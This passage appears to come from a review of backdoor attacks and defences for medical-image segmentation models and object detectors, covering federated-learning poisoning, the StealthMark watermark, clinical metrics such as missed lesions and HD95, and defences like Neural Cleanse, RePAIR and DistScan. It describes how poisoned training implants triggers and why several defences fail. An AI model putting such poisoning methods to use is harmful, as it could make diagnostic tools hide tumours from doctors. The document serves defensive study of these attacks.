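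Hospitals can also train a model together without exchanging scans. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' scans and sends only the changes in its weights to a central server, which combines them. This protects privacy, but whoever runs the server can't inspect the images or masks.

Sudheer and co-authors report a backdoor success rate of 94.1% in a preprint on brain MRI with ten participants. The rate was still 87.0% after 15 more rounds in which every participant trained honestly. The model's accuracy on its main task was 86.1%. These scores appear to be for classification, so they don't show that a malicious hospital could control a tumour's outline in the same way.

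### A backdoor that leaves the mask alone

The most extensive recent test on medical segmentation models is *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a backdoor to help a model's owner prove that someone has copied the model. It covers five networks, including SAM and MedSAM, a version of SAM adapted to medical images, and uses heart MRI, heart ultrasound, photographs of the retina and colonoscopy images.

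The network first gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the structure, such as the left atrium of the heart. A threshold such as 0.5 then turns these probabilities into a mask. In ordinary training, the target probability for background pixels is 0. For images with a trigger, Yu and colleagues raise it to 0.05. This is still well below the threshold, so the pixels remain background and the mask doesn't change.

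To check a suspected copy, the owner submits triggered images and runs the output probabilities through a simple classifier, trained beforehand on such outputs, to detect the trigger's effect. If the classifier detects it, software displays a QR code that identifies the owner. The check fails if the copy returns only finished masks rather than probabilities.

Yu and colleagues define the success rate only as successful attempts divided by all attempts, but it seems to be how often the simple classifier correctly tells triggered from untriggered outputs. It does not measure whether the mask is wrong. The results fit this reading. Half the test images carry a trigger, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the success rate was 50.7% when the researchers raised the background probability by only 0.001. When they raised it by 0.05, the rate was 99.5%.

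A rate of 50% therefore probably means complete failure in *StealthMark*, whereas in *FIBA* it would mean that half the tumour's pixels had changed. Among the weaker results, Trans-UNet, one of the five networks, scored between 50% and 61% on colonoscopy images, not much better than chance.

The abstract gives attack success rates above 95% for SAM with less than a 1% drop in Dice score, but the full results are slightly less consistent. The success rate on SAM exceeded 95% in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. The two exceptions both used a black border as the trigger, with rates of 86.0% on retinal images and 76.7% on colonoscopy images. SAM's Dice score on retinal images fell from 60.7% to 58.4% with a noise trigger. The largest drop in Dice score for any network was Swin-UNet's on colonoscopy images, from 73.2% to 60.3%.

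Even so, a patch of 4 by 4 pixels had a success rate of 99.0% against SAM on colonoscopy images of 256 by 256, while a patch of 2 by 2 had 54.0%. A tiny trigger can evidently influence the output over a large area. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, by contrast, a simple patch almost never made SAM 2 return an empty mask. The owner in *StealthMark* has the advantage that half the training images carry the trigger and the training loss includes a term for the backdoor. The change is also small and uniform, so the model doesn't have to override its evidence about where the structure is.

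Black borders were a poor trigger because colonoscopy images often have them already. When Yu and colleagues ran their check on images without an added trigger, 43–56% gave false alarms, depending on the network. For SAM, the published false-alarm rates with text and patches are 0.0012% and 0.0073%. These can't be percentages of the 798 test images, since a single image is 0.13%. They may be fractions printed as percentages, which would make them about one image and six images.

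The method's main medical advantage is that these false alarms should leave the mask unchanged, whereas with an ordinary backdoor each one could show a doctor a wrong mask. Five clinicians who viewed original and triggered images without knowing which was which found that the triggers did not interfere with diagnosis.

### From pixels to patients

*StealthMark* is an extreme case of a high success rate with almost no harm. A low pixel rate can also accompany a serious error. The table below gives four invented results for spherical tumours. A voxel is the equivalent of a pixel in a three-dimensional scan.

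| Effect of the backdoor | Tumour voxels lost | Dice | Tumours missed | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 mm tumour shrinks by 3 mm on all sides | 49% | 0.68 | 0 of 1 | 3 mm |
| A 30 mm tumour loses one half | 50% | 0.67 | 0 of 1 | 13.5 mm |
| One of two 30 mm tumours vanishes | 50% | 0.67 | 1 of 2 | Depends on how far apart they are |
| Five 6 mm tumours vanish, one of 30 mm remains | 4% | 0.98 | 5 of 6 | Depends on where they are |

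The first three results look nearly the same when measured in voxels or by Dice score, but they are different mistakes for a surgeon or a radiotherapist. The last one has an excellent Dice score, but it makes a patient with six tumours seem to have only one, and that patient may get an operation that makes no sense for someone with six.

**Missed lesions** are the most direct measure when the mask is meant to find disease. The evaluator has to specify how much of a tumour the mask must still cover for the tumour to count as found. *FIBA*'s pixel rate of 71% doesn't show how many tumours would count as missed.

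**Volume error** matters when doctors use the mask to follow a tumour's growth or to plan a dose. Yu and colleagues report volume similarity, which is

1 − |predicted volume − true volume| ÷ (predicted volume + true volume).

A mask of the right size in the wrong place scores a perfect 1, so this measure isn't enough on its own. For example, a model that exactly reproduced the rotated spleen masks Xu and colleagues used for training would score 1.

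The unpoisoned SAM has a Dice score of 90.5% and a volume similarity of 85.4% on colonoscopy images. For any single mask, volume similarity can't be lower than Dice, because two regions can't share more voxels than the smaller one contains. The researchers must have calculated the two scores from different outputs or averaged them in different ways, so the volume figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

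**Boundary distance** measures how far the predicted outline lies from the true one. A common version, HD95, measures the distance from each point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, takes the 95th percentile in each direction, and reports the larger value. It distinguishes the first two rows of the table, which Dice does not. In radiotherapy, an error of a few millimetres can leave the edge of a tumour without the full dose.

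Researchers who study ordinary segmentation already publish such distances. According to Linardos (2025), the best method in a federated brain-tumour challenge had mean Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for three tumour regions and mean HD95 values of 32 to 34 mm, which are large distances for a brain. Stray regions far from the tumour in a few patients can greatly raise the mean HD95, and so can a fixed penalty for an empty mask, so the median and the number of complete misses are also useful.

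HD95 is undefined when a backdoor attack erases a patient's only tumour, because there is no predicted outline. An evaluator who drops those patients removes the attack's most successful cases from the average. Evaluators therefore have to report missed lesions first, then HD95 for the tumours that the model still detects.

Attack studies rarely evaluate their results in this much detail. *FIBA* reports tumour IoU and pixel success but no missed lesions, volume errors, boundary distances or per-patient results. *StealthMark* also reports the volume score, while Xu and colleagues rely on Dice. These papers show that a trigger changes the output, but they do not measure how often it would mislead a doctor, the kind of clinical question that *Metrics reloaded* starts from.

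Counting pixels also gives more weight to patients whose scans have thinner slices. The kidney scans in *FIBA* have slices between 1 and 5 mm thick. A tumour 50 mm tall appears in about 50 slices at 1 mm and 10 at 5 mm. Unless the evaluator resamples the scans to one thickness, a patient scanned at 1 mm counts five times as much as a patient with an identical tumour scanned at 5 mm.

The same care applies to hospitals, which use different scanners and settings. *MedFL-Stress* (Naseer and Butt, 2026) tests federated brain-tumour segmentation under such differences in MRI appearance, but without backdoors. A backdoor could make these differences much more dangerous if its trigger resembled something that one hospital's scanner adds to every image, such as a black border. Suppose ten hospitals each contribute the same number of tumours and the model normally misses 5% of them. If the backdoor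 makes it miss 90% at one hospital, the overall miss rate is 13.5%, which could be mistaken for the result of a mediocre model. The miss rate for that hospital alone would reveal the problem immediately.

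## Finding and removing backdoors when there is no single label

A high miss rate at one hospital reveals a backdoor only after it has affected patients. A defender would rather find it before anyone uses the model, or at least catch triggered images as they arrive. Researchers have developed many ways to do this for classifiers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, point out that these methods implicitly assume a single label per image, which an object detector doesn't give. A segmentation model doesn't give one either.

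### Reconstructing the trigger in a classifier

Neural Cleanse (2019), one of the best-known defences, searches a finished classifier for something that behaves like a trigger. The defender needs some clean images but doesn't have to know what the real trigger looks like. For each class t, the search adjusts a pattern Δ and a stencil s, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and controls where the pattern covers the image x. The altered image is

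x′ = (1 − s) × x + s × Δ,

and the search tries to minimise

(average loss when every x′ has the label t) + λ × (sum of s).

The first term pushes all images towards class t, whatever they show. The second keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Making a model label every picture "bird" normally takes a large added pattern, but a small square may be enough if the model has a backdoor. Suppose the smallest patterns that work for nine of ten classes cover 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120 pixels, while the one for "bird" covers only 12. The median size is 97.5 pixels, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Multiplying that distance by the usual factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 18.5. "Bird" is 85.5 pixels below the median, or 4.6 of these units, well beyond the usual limit of 2. The defender now has a suspect class and an approximate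 trigger, and can retrain the model to ignore the trigger.

### 342 pairs instead of 19 classes

Suppose the model segments street scenes into 19 classes and the backdoor makes it label cars as road. A search for a small pattern that makes the model label every pixel as road would probably find nothing, because the backdoor doesn't affect the sky or the buildings. Each search needs a victim class as well as a target class, and must keep the labels of all other pixels unchanged. That means 19 × 18 = 342 searches instead of 19, which at ten minutes each would take 57 hours instead of about three. With the 150 classes of ADE20K, there are 22,350 pairs.

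The search takes more work when the trigger's position varies. A single stencil works if the trigger always sits in the same corner. But if the trigger has to be on or near a car, a fixed stencil that covers the car in one image may cover the sky in the next. The search then has to move the pattern with the victim object or try several positions. Trying nine positions for each pair would take 3,078 searches.

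For some attacks, the defender also needs to know the target region. If a backdoor makes a segmentation model label part of an empty road as a car, the defender doesn't know where the car should appear or what shape it should have. With a detector, the false box can have any position and size. A disappearance attack has no target class, so the defender has to search for patterns that suppress boxes instead.

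Even the results of a complete search would be hard to interpret. The outlier test relies on clean classes needing patterns of roughly similar size, but the size needed can vary greatly between pairs of classes even without a backdoor. For example, a patch of a few pixels can completely cover a distant cyclist, and a bus may need little alteration to pass for a truck.

Segment Cleanse, by Mao and colleagues, adapts Neural Cleanse to segmentation by reconstructing possible triggers on objects and then retraining the model. *RePAIR* tested it with 1,000 clean images. On DeepLabV3+, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 4% for all four car-to-road attacks that used a pasted pattern. But the ASR stayed at 86.2% for the car-to-road attack from *ConSeg*, which uses a natural object as its trigger, and at 96.9% for the attack that adds nonexistent cars to the output. For the car-to-person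 attack, it fell only from 97.0% to 94.2%. On SegFormer, the ASR stayed at or above 21% for all eight attacks. The retraining changed only the decoder, the later part of the network, which may have limited its effect.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

Other defences don't need to find the trigger. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean images in the hope of removing the backdoor. Pruning removes the internal channels that are least active on clean images, in case the backdoor depends on them. Neither method assumes a single label, so both are easy to apply to segmentation.

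Lan and colleagues tried them on DeepLabV3 after poisoning 20% of Cityscapes. The table gives the share of car pixels that still became road.

| Version of the attack | No defence | Fine-tuned, 1% clean data | Fine-tuned, 5% | Fine-tuned, 10% | 30 of 256 channels pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 93.04% | 91.10% | 41.68% | 7.70% | 84.26% |
| Next to a car | 95.46% | 95.20% | 59.13% | 55.08% | 93.52% |
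| Random position and random labels | 96.75% | 95.53% | 47.12% | 29.48% | 92.72% |

Clean data amounting to 10% of the dataset, about 300 images, was nearly enough to remove the plain attack. The version trained with nearby triggers still changed more than half of the car pixels, and doubling the clean data from 5% to 10% had lowered that share by only four percentage points. A defender who had tested only the plain attack would have greatly overestimated the protection.

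Pruning harmed the model's performance on clean images more than it weakened the backdoor. Removing 30 channels from a model backdoored with the plain attack lowered its clean mIoU from 73.19 to 57.75, but the model still labeled 84% of car pixels as road when the trigger was present.

### Six defences against nine attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested six defences, including pruning and fine-tuning, against three earlier attacks and six of their own. Pruning up to 10% of the channels in the last layer changed the attacks' success rates by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on 10% clean data lowered the success rate of their car-to-road attack from 94.3% to 52.9% and that of the Influencer attack from 83.1% to 38.7%.

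After fine-tuning, the rates for their attacks stayed 10 to 20 points above those of the strongest earlier attack, and they conclude that their attacks resist fine-tuning better. But much of that gap existed before fine-tuning. Their car-to-person attack was 10.4 points ahead of the Influencer attack without a defence and 10.3 points ahead after fine-tuning.

During training, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses each example's loss to pick out likely poisoned images, then reduces their influence. In segmentation, a poisoned image's correctly labelled pixels dilute the effect of the mislabelled ones on its loss. Zhang and colleagues found that the losses of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily. After ABL, eight of the nine attacks still had success rates between 55% and 91%. The researchers say that ABL can mitigate the ninth, the black line, because its success rate was 15.9% after the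 defence, but it was only 18.2% before.

The other three defences try to recognise triggered images when the model is in use:

- **STRIP** blends other pictures into the image. A backdoored classifier tends to keep giving the target label, so its class probabilities have low entropy, meaning that they are concentrated on few classes. For segmentation, Zhang and colleagues calculated the entropy at each pixel and combined the values into one score.
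- **TeCo** checks whether the model copes equally well with different kinds of damage to the image, such as noise and blur. The adapted version applies 15 kinds and measures how far mIoU drops.
- **Beatrix** looks for unusual relationships among the model's internal features. The adapted version examines the features of one class, either the largest in the image or a class chosen in advance.

The table gives the range over the nine attacks. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

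| Defence | Triggered images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 2–11% | 0.43–0.52 |
| TeCo, most sensitive setting | 12–38% | 0.48–0.61 |
| Beatrix, largest class | 0–10% | 0.50–0.53 |
| Beatrix, cars | 0–55% | 0.50–0.66 |

Some of the accuracy figures for STRIP can't be right. The test used 250 clean and 250 triggered images. In the pavement-to-road attack, STRIP caught 3.6% of the triggered images, so its accuracy could not exceed 51.8%, but the published figure is 63.6%. The AUROC values still support the conclusion that STRIP failed.

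Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the small, local changes that segmentation attacks make. The adaptations of STRIP and TeCo probably made the problem worse, because they reduce a whole mask to one number. If cars cover 7% of a picture and the entropy of their pixels halves, the average over the picture falls by only about 3.5%. Scoring each class or region separately would test the same ideas better. Beatrix comes closer to this when it examines only cars, but it still caught no more than 20% of triggered images in eight of the nine attacks.

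### Repairing individual pixels

*RePAIR* corrects the mask pixel by pixel. It relies on the fact that a backdoor can change a model's final decision more than its internal features. A car that the model labels as road may still have the features of a car in an earlier layer.

The defence first has to find the victim and target classes. In DeepLabV3+, it averages the internal features of the pixels the model assigns to each class. It then gives every pixel a second, internal label, which is the class whose average is most similar to the pixel's features. If many pixels have the internal label "car" and the output label "road", that pair is suspicious. Counting these disagreements lets the defence compare all 342 pairs without searching for a trigger for each one. In SegFormer, the evidence is spread over several layers, so *RePAIR* uses a small statistical model to combine it.

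These steps need no correct masks, and some of the images can carry the trigger. Some probably must, since an inactive backdoor is unlikely to make the two labels differ.

*RePAIR* next selects reference images for which the model's internal features for the victim class still look normal. The defence stays off if fewer than 24 images pass this check, or if the selected images cover less than 75% of the classes.

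*RePAIR* corrects each new image's predictions without changing the model's weights. It flags suspicious road pixels, moves their features towards those of reference cars and runs the rest of the network again. If the network still labels a pixel as road, the defence can adjust the model's raw scores directly. Suppose "car" scores 3 and "road" scores 5, but "car" should lead by 1 based on the reference images. The full correction adds 1.5 to "car" and subtracts 1.5 from "road", giving 4.5 and 3.5.

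The paper also derives a limit on the remaining success rate:

ASR after ≤ ASR before × [m + (1 − m) × r] + n.

Here m is the share of successfully attacked pixels that the defence misses, r is the share of flagged pixels that remain labelled road, and n is the share of victim pixels that the defence changes to road. If the original rate is 95%, m is 5%, r is 2% and n is zero, at most 6.6% of the car pixels remain labelled road.

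The table shows the results on Cityscapes at 10% poisoning.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, before | DeepLabV3+, after | SegFormer, before | SegFormer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer, trigger next to a car | 88.56% | 1.18% | 26.43% | 0.00% |
| Influencer, random labels | 97.41% | 1.01% | 28.71% | 0.00% |
| *ConSeg* | 86.23% | 1.51% | 89.15% | 0.54% |
| Mao and colleagues, trigger on the object | 60.83% | 1.10% | 45.32% | 0.00% |
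| Zhang and colleagues, car to road | 95.49% | 2.35% | 87.39% | 0.00% |
| Zhang and colleagues, car to person | 97.03% | 1.00% | 86.24% | 0.00% |
| Zhang and colleagues, road to car | 96.87% | 0.46% | 94.11% | 0.00% |
| Zhang and colleagues, pavement to road | 96.82% | 7.86% | 95.46% | 0.31% |

This defence worked more consistently than any other in the comparison, although Segment Cleanse did slightly better on three of the DeepLabV3+ attacks. Average clean mIoU rose from 73.3 to 74.5 on DeepLabV3+ but fell from 75.8 to 72.3 on SegFormer, so the repair also altered correct predictions there.

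All eight attacks poison only the training data. An attacker who controls training could try to erase the internal evidence that *RePAIR* needs. BadVSFM, which gives every triggered frame the same internal features, would leave little trace of the original object.

### Whether the victim class comes back

A lower ASR doesn't prove that the cars have reappeared. It falls whenever a car pixel stops being labelled as road, even if the new label is "building". Suppose a backdoor relabels 950 of a tumour's 1,000 pixels as liver, and compare three possible defences:

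| Output on the triggered slice | Tumour pixels labelled liver (ASR) | Tumour pixels labelled tumour | Tumour IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 900 pixels return to tumour | 5% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 900 pixels become kidney | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |
| The whole tumour returns, along with 3,000 false tumour pixels | 0% | 100% | 0.25 |

The second and third rows have the same ASR, but only the defence in the second row lets a surgeon see the tumour. The last row has the best ASR, yet the outlined tumour is four times its true size. An evaluation therefore needs to report the share of victim pixels restored to their true class and the IoU of that class, both on triggered images. An unpoisoned model's scores on the same images show how much recovery is possible.

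*RePAIR* cites its high mIoU-A as evidence that it recovers the attacked classes. That score leaves out the victim pixels, so it can't show whether they recovered. The method pushes these pixels towards the victim class, so many probably recovered, but neither mIoU-A nor ASR measures how many.

In the same experiments, ABL cut the success rate of the *ConSeg* attack on SegFormer from 89.2% to 0.7%, but its average clean mIoU over the eight attacks was only 22.5. A model that segments clean images so badly is unlikely to have restored the cars properly. The settings included no recovery training after ABL removed the suspected backdoor, which may explain much of the damage. Fine-tuning also left DeepLabV3+ with an average clean mIoU of 37.7, so its lower attack success rates don't show that it repaired the model either.

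For detectors, the true detection rate that Dunnett and colleagues used to evaluate attacks could serve the same purpose.

### When the attack is too weak to test a defence

*RePAIR* includes no defence results for ADE20K because the attacks barely worked there. Five car-to-road attacks had success rates between 2.4% and 4.9% on the two networks, again at 10% poisoning. Some of those successes may be ordinary segmentation errors, and lowering the rates to zero would have been very little evidence that a defence works.

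Backdoors can work on this dataset, since Li and colleagues' person-to-palm attack succeeded on it at about twice that poisoning rate. Cars may appear in too few of its varied scenes to give the model enough poisoned examples, but *RePAIR* doesn't test this.

Three of the five attacks were also weak on PASCAL VOC, where they changed only 12–16% of person pixels on DeepLabV3+. Lan and colleagues had reported about 95% for their attacks at the same poisoning rate, but they used 10,582 training images and *RePAIR* lists 1,464, so *RePAIR* probably poisoned about 146 images, compared with their 1,058. *RePAIR* lowered the success rates of the two stronger VOC attacks on DeepLabV3+ from 99.7% to 8.5% and from 92.1% to 19.7%. The second result is much worse than any on Cityscapes. The "background" class in VOC covers everything outside 20 kinds of object, and the paper suggests that ordinary confusion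 with such a varied class can hide the signs of a backdoor.

### Scanning object detectors

Chan and colleagues proposed an entropy check called Detector Cleanse alongside their *BadDet* attacks. Like STRIP, it mixes in content from clean images, but it does so for each predicted box and looks for unusual entropy in that box's class probabilities, which avoids averaging over the whole scene. Disappearance attacks are harder to detect this way because the box that needs testing may be missing from the final output.

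ODSCAN (2024) reconstructs triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. It narrows the search by assuming that the trigger is local and changes a particular victim class into a particular target class. Wang and colleagues, who developed a rival method, tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect the whole scene, which it was not designed to find. It flagged none of the 216 backdoored detectors. They explain that these attacks have no specific victim-target pair, and that ODSCAN searches for solid-coloured patches, so it can't properly reconstruct a chessboard trigger.

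DistScan checks an object detector for a backdoor without searching for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and counts the candidate boxes in each class before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It then compares each class's share of the candidates with its frequency in the training data. The two should be similar in a clean detector, but backdoor training can shift the shares even when no trigger is present.

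DistScan measures the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Suppose the training objects are 60% cars, 30% people and 10% dogs. If a detector's candidates are 58%, 31% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0002. If they are 40%, 50% and 10%, it is about 0.023, about a hundred times as large.

Wang and colleagues trained 18 backdoored detectors for each combination of attack, network and dataset. The table shows how many DistScan caught.

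| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload with false boxes | 18 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Blindness to all objects | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Relabel all objects | 18 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

It caught 204 of the 216, or 94%, but these results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the detection threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models they were testing. They also seem to have chosen it separately for each attack, since the false-alarm rate for clean YOLOv5 models on COCO is 5.6% in the blindness test and zero in the other two. A real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was still between 0.91 and 1.00.

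The pool also contained only very effective backdoors, because the researchers discarded any model whose mAP on triggered images was 0.05 or higher. In another test with the more local attacks from *BadDet* and two additional networks, DistScan's mean AUROC fell to 0.87, while ODSCAN's was 0.58.

DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. On Faster R-CNN it uses cropped pictures of single objects. When it used randomly chosen full images from VOC instead, its accuracy on the overload attack fell from 97% to 56%, close to guessing. Raising the minimum confidence for counting a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered its average accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68%.

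The defender also needs accurate class frequencies. An attacker who supplies both the model and the description of its training data could adjust the published frequencies to match the backdoored detector. Even when DistScan correctly flags a model as untrustworthy, it does not identify triggered images or restore the missing boxes.
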